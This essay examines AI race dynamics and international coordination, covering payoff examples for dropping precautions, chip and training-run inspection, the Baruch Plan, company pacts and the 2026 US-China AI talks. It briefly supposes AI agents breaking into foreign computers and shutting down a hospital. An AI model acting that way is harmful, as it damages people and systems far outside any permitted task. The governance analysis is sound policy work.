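Suppose two rivals learn that they are level. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and dropping all precautions adds risk equivalent to a loss of 20. If dropping precautions raises a rival's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, the rival gains 40, which outweighs the added risk, so it will drop them. If its chance rises only to 60%, it gains 8 and will keep them. In that case, openness about their positions does no harm, and it can calm a government that had imagined a much closer race.

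By this reasoning, openness may be safer between countries than between companies. If adequate testing takes three months, a country seven months behind can't win just by skipping the tests, but a company two months behind could.

Information about AI also arrives late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies whose internal capabilities become visible only later, when they deploy a system. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals do. When they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each continuing while it waits for the others to stop.

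A long lead makes it less dangerous for the leader to discover cheating late. Suppose both sides stop, and the follower, seven months behind, secretly resumes at full speed. If the leader needs three months to find out and another month to restart, it is still three months ahead. With a two-month lead, it would be two months behind. The follower has no lead to protect it, and if the leader cheated for the same four months, the follower would be 11 months behind. It therefore has good reason to demand stricter inspection than the leader thinks necessary.

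### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later check where it is. Large data centres are also hard to hide, since they take years to build, use as much electricity as a city and give off heat that satellites can detect.

| | What inspectors could check | What they might miss |
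|---|---|---|
| Chips | Production, sales and location | Chips that someone hid or smuggled before the deal |
| Data centres | Size, power use and new construction | Small sites, or secret work inside an ordinary site |
| Training runs | Records from a sample of chips | Runs on undeclared chips, and better training methods |
| Finished models | Results of joint tests | Models the developer never shows them, and hidden faults |

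Checking a training run is harder because inspectors must find out what the chips were computing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training and that the developer keep records of the run. Inspectors would sample the chips, repeat small parts of the declared training, and check that the fingerprints matched.

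Inspectors can check declared chips effectively with a small sample. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. But the sample doesn't cover chips that the country never declared. With cooling, 10,000 modern AI chips use roughly 14 megawatts, which wouldn't be unusual for a large factory. A secret site of that size couldn't match the biggest projects, but it could improve a stolen model.

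Recursive self-improvement would make inspection even harder, because research by a trained model looks like ordinary work for customers from the outside. Inspectors would need to know what the model was working on, and a government might not let foreigners see that.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up a decisive weapon, the atomic bomb, while it was still the only country that had it. The offer began with a March 1946 report by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which drew heavily on the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's ideas. The group thought that inspectors could never reliably catch a country diverting uranium from power stations to bombs. It therefore proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant run by a country would then break the rules, so inspectors would not have to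 work out what it was for.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen for the task, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The plan would take effect in stages. Countries would first open their uranium deposits to a survey and put the controls in place. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system was working.

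Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The Soviet Union objected that under Baruch's plan the Americans would keep their bombs and the knowledge of how to make them while foreigners inspected Soviet territory and took over part of Soviet industry. It also expected the United States and its friends to outvote it in the new authority.

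In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect without Soviet consent. The commission suspended its work in July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test.

The order of the steps was a real obstacle. The United States would disarm only after it had seen inspection work, and the Soviet Union would accept inspection only after the United States had disarmed. Smaller steps, such as dismantling a few bombs for each region that opened to inspectors, might have helped because neither side would have risked much at once. But they might not have been enough, because Stalin had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 to build a bomb and may have intended to finish it whatever the terms. The United States also invited distrust by testing two atomic bombs in the Pacific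 during the talks.

Oppenheimer's approach would be harder to apply to AI. Uranium is mined in particular places, and a power station doesn't need bomb-grade material. The chips used to train a dangerous model are also used to serve ordinary customers, so an international authority would have to either own much of the computing industry or allow national data centres and inspect them.

### Cooperation between companies

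In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shared its values if that project came close to building AGI first. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years as a typical trigger.

If followers kept such a promise, the leader could test its system without fearing that they would overtake it. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to high-level AI. A company with billions of dollars at stake can nearly always conclude that its rival has the wrong values or isn't close enough, and nobody outside the company could force it to stop competing.

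Competition law also limits what companies can promise each other. American and European law forbids competitors to restrict output or divide markets, and an agreement to delay new models could look like a violation. Regulators would also get involved if a rival merged with the leader to assist it. Companies have more freedom to share test results, warn each other of security flaws or develop common standards, provided they don't use these exchanges to coordinate prices or release dates. The waiver Amodei wants would matter most for a joint slowdown.

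On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit noted that it is voluntary and that no court can enforce it. The commitments could make each company more careful, but they do not assure a leader that its rivals will slow down when it does, and a leader needs that assurance before giving up some of its lead.

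### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. Both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, which is a much weaker commitment than a limit on development.

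Even the incident channel needs much preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree which ones to share. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing public about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

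The channel would be most valuable after something like the Hugging Face attack. If American AI agents shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident. A call from Washington would be of limited help, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Washington would have to back up its claim with records of what the agents did, and those records might reveal secrets about the model.

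Bessent has since described wider aims. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. On 20 November, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that AI should never carry out major military actions on its own. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. By contrast, both governments' published accounts of a November 2024 meeting between Xi and President Biden said that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

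China supports talks on safety but objects to the American restrictions that accompany them. When he met Trump in Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules on renting advanced chips remotely, and two Chinese ministries protested. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in a state newspaper, calls it contradictory for Washington to promote cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

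The same complaint could be made about Amodei's version of pacing, which asks China to coordinate on safety while democracies tighten chip controls to stay ahead. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen did not commit China to anything of that kind. Chinese leaders might see a general slowdown as a way to freeze American superiority, and would probably want chips in exchange. The US government shows no sign of offering them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

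The next round of talks was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. Gilad Abiri argued in a Caixin opinion piece published three days earlier, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the talks should cover what developers must do before releasing a system. But Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by VOA, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations allow, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. That fits the bargaining example, in which a follower with good prospects demands a lot in return.

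*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) sets out Amodei's list of possible agreements, from easy to hard. Countries could begin by banning certain dangerous uses, then test models for severe risks, create a global standards body, and perhaps limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He thinks a broad slowdown would be much harder to achieve because the temptation to cheat could be enormous. In his view, any agreement must either have strong verification or be so limited that cheating would bring no overwhelming military advantage. The incident channel easily meets the second condition, since a country that failed to report an accident would gain very little.

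### Does cooperation only help the follower?

Trump opposes slowing down because, in words that Kumari quotes, "whoever wins AI wins". A stronger argument against cooperation is that a follower has an interest in any arrangement that holds the leader back. If the follower gets chips or access to models, it can use them to catch up, and it may ignore any limit it signs. China's chip companies would also keep improving during a pause, which might shrink the American advantage in computing power.

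This is a good argument against handing over chips or advanced models without inspection. It is weaker against limits that both sides keep, since a leader that slows no more than its rival keeps its lead. It is weaker still against sharing safety methods. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the rival will deploy first, and sharing a method cuts the risk of disaster from the rival's system from 50% to 40%. The leader's own risk then falls by three percentage points. Whether that reduction justifies sharing the method depends on how much the method also helps the rival's capabilities.

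Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the leader can influence what its rival does. They illustrate the case for racing with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is always better if the rival's choice is fixed, but a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too. If the rival responds to racing by racing 90% of the time, racing yields an average of 2.2, and holding back is better if the rival is more than 73% likely to hold back too. They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the 73% is only illustrative.

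No American president could be 73% sure today that China would cooperate. But a leader could test China's response before committing further. It could hold back for a month, say publicly what it would count as a matching step, and watch for it. If China did nothing, the leader would have lost at most one month of a seven-month lead.
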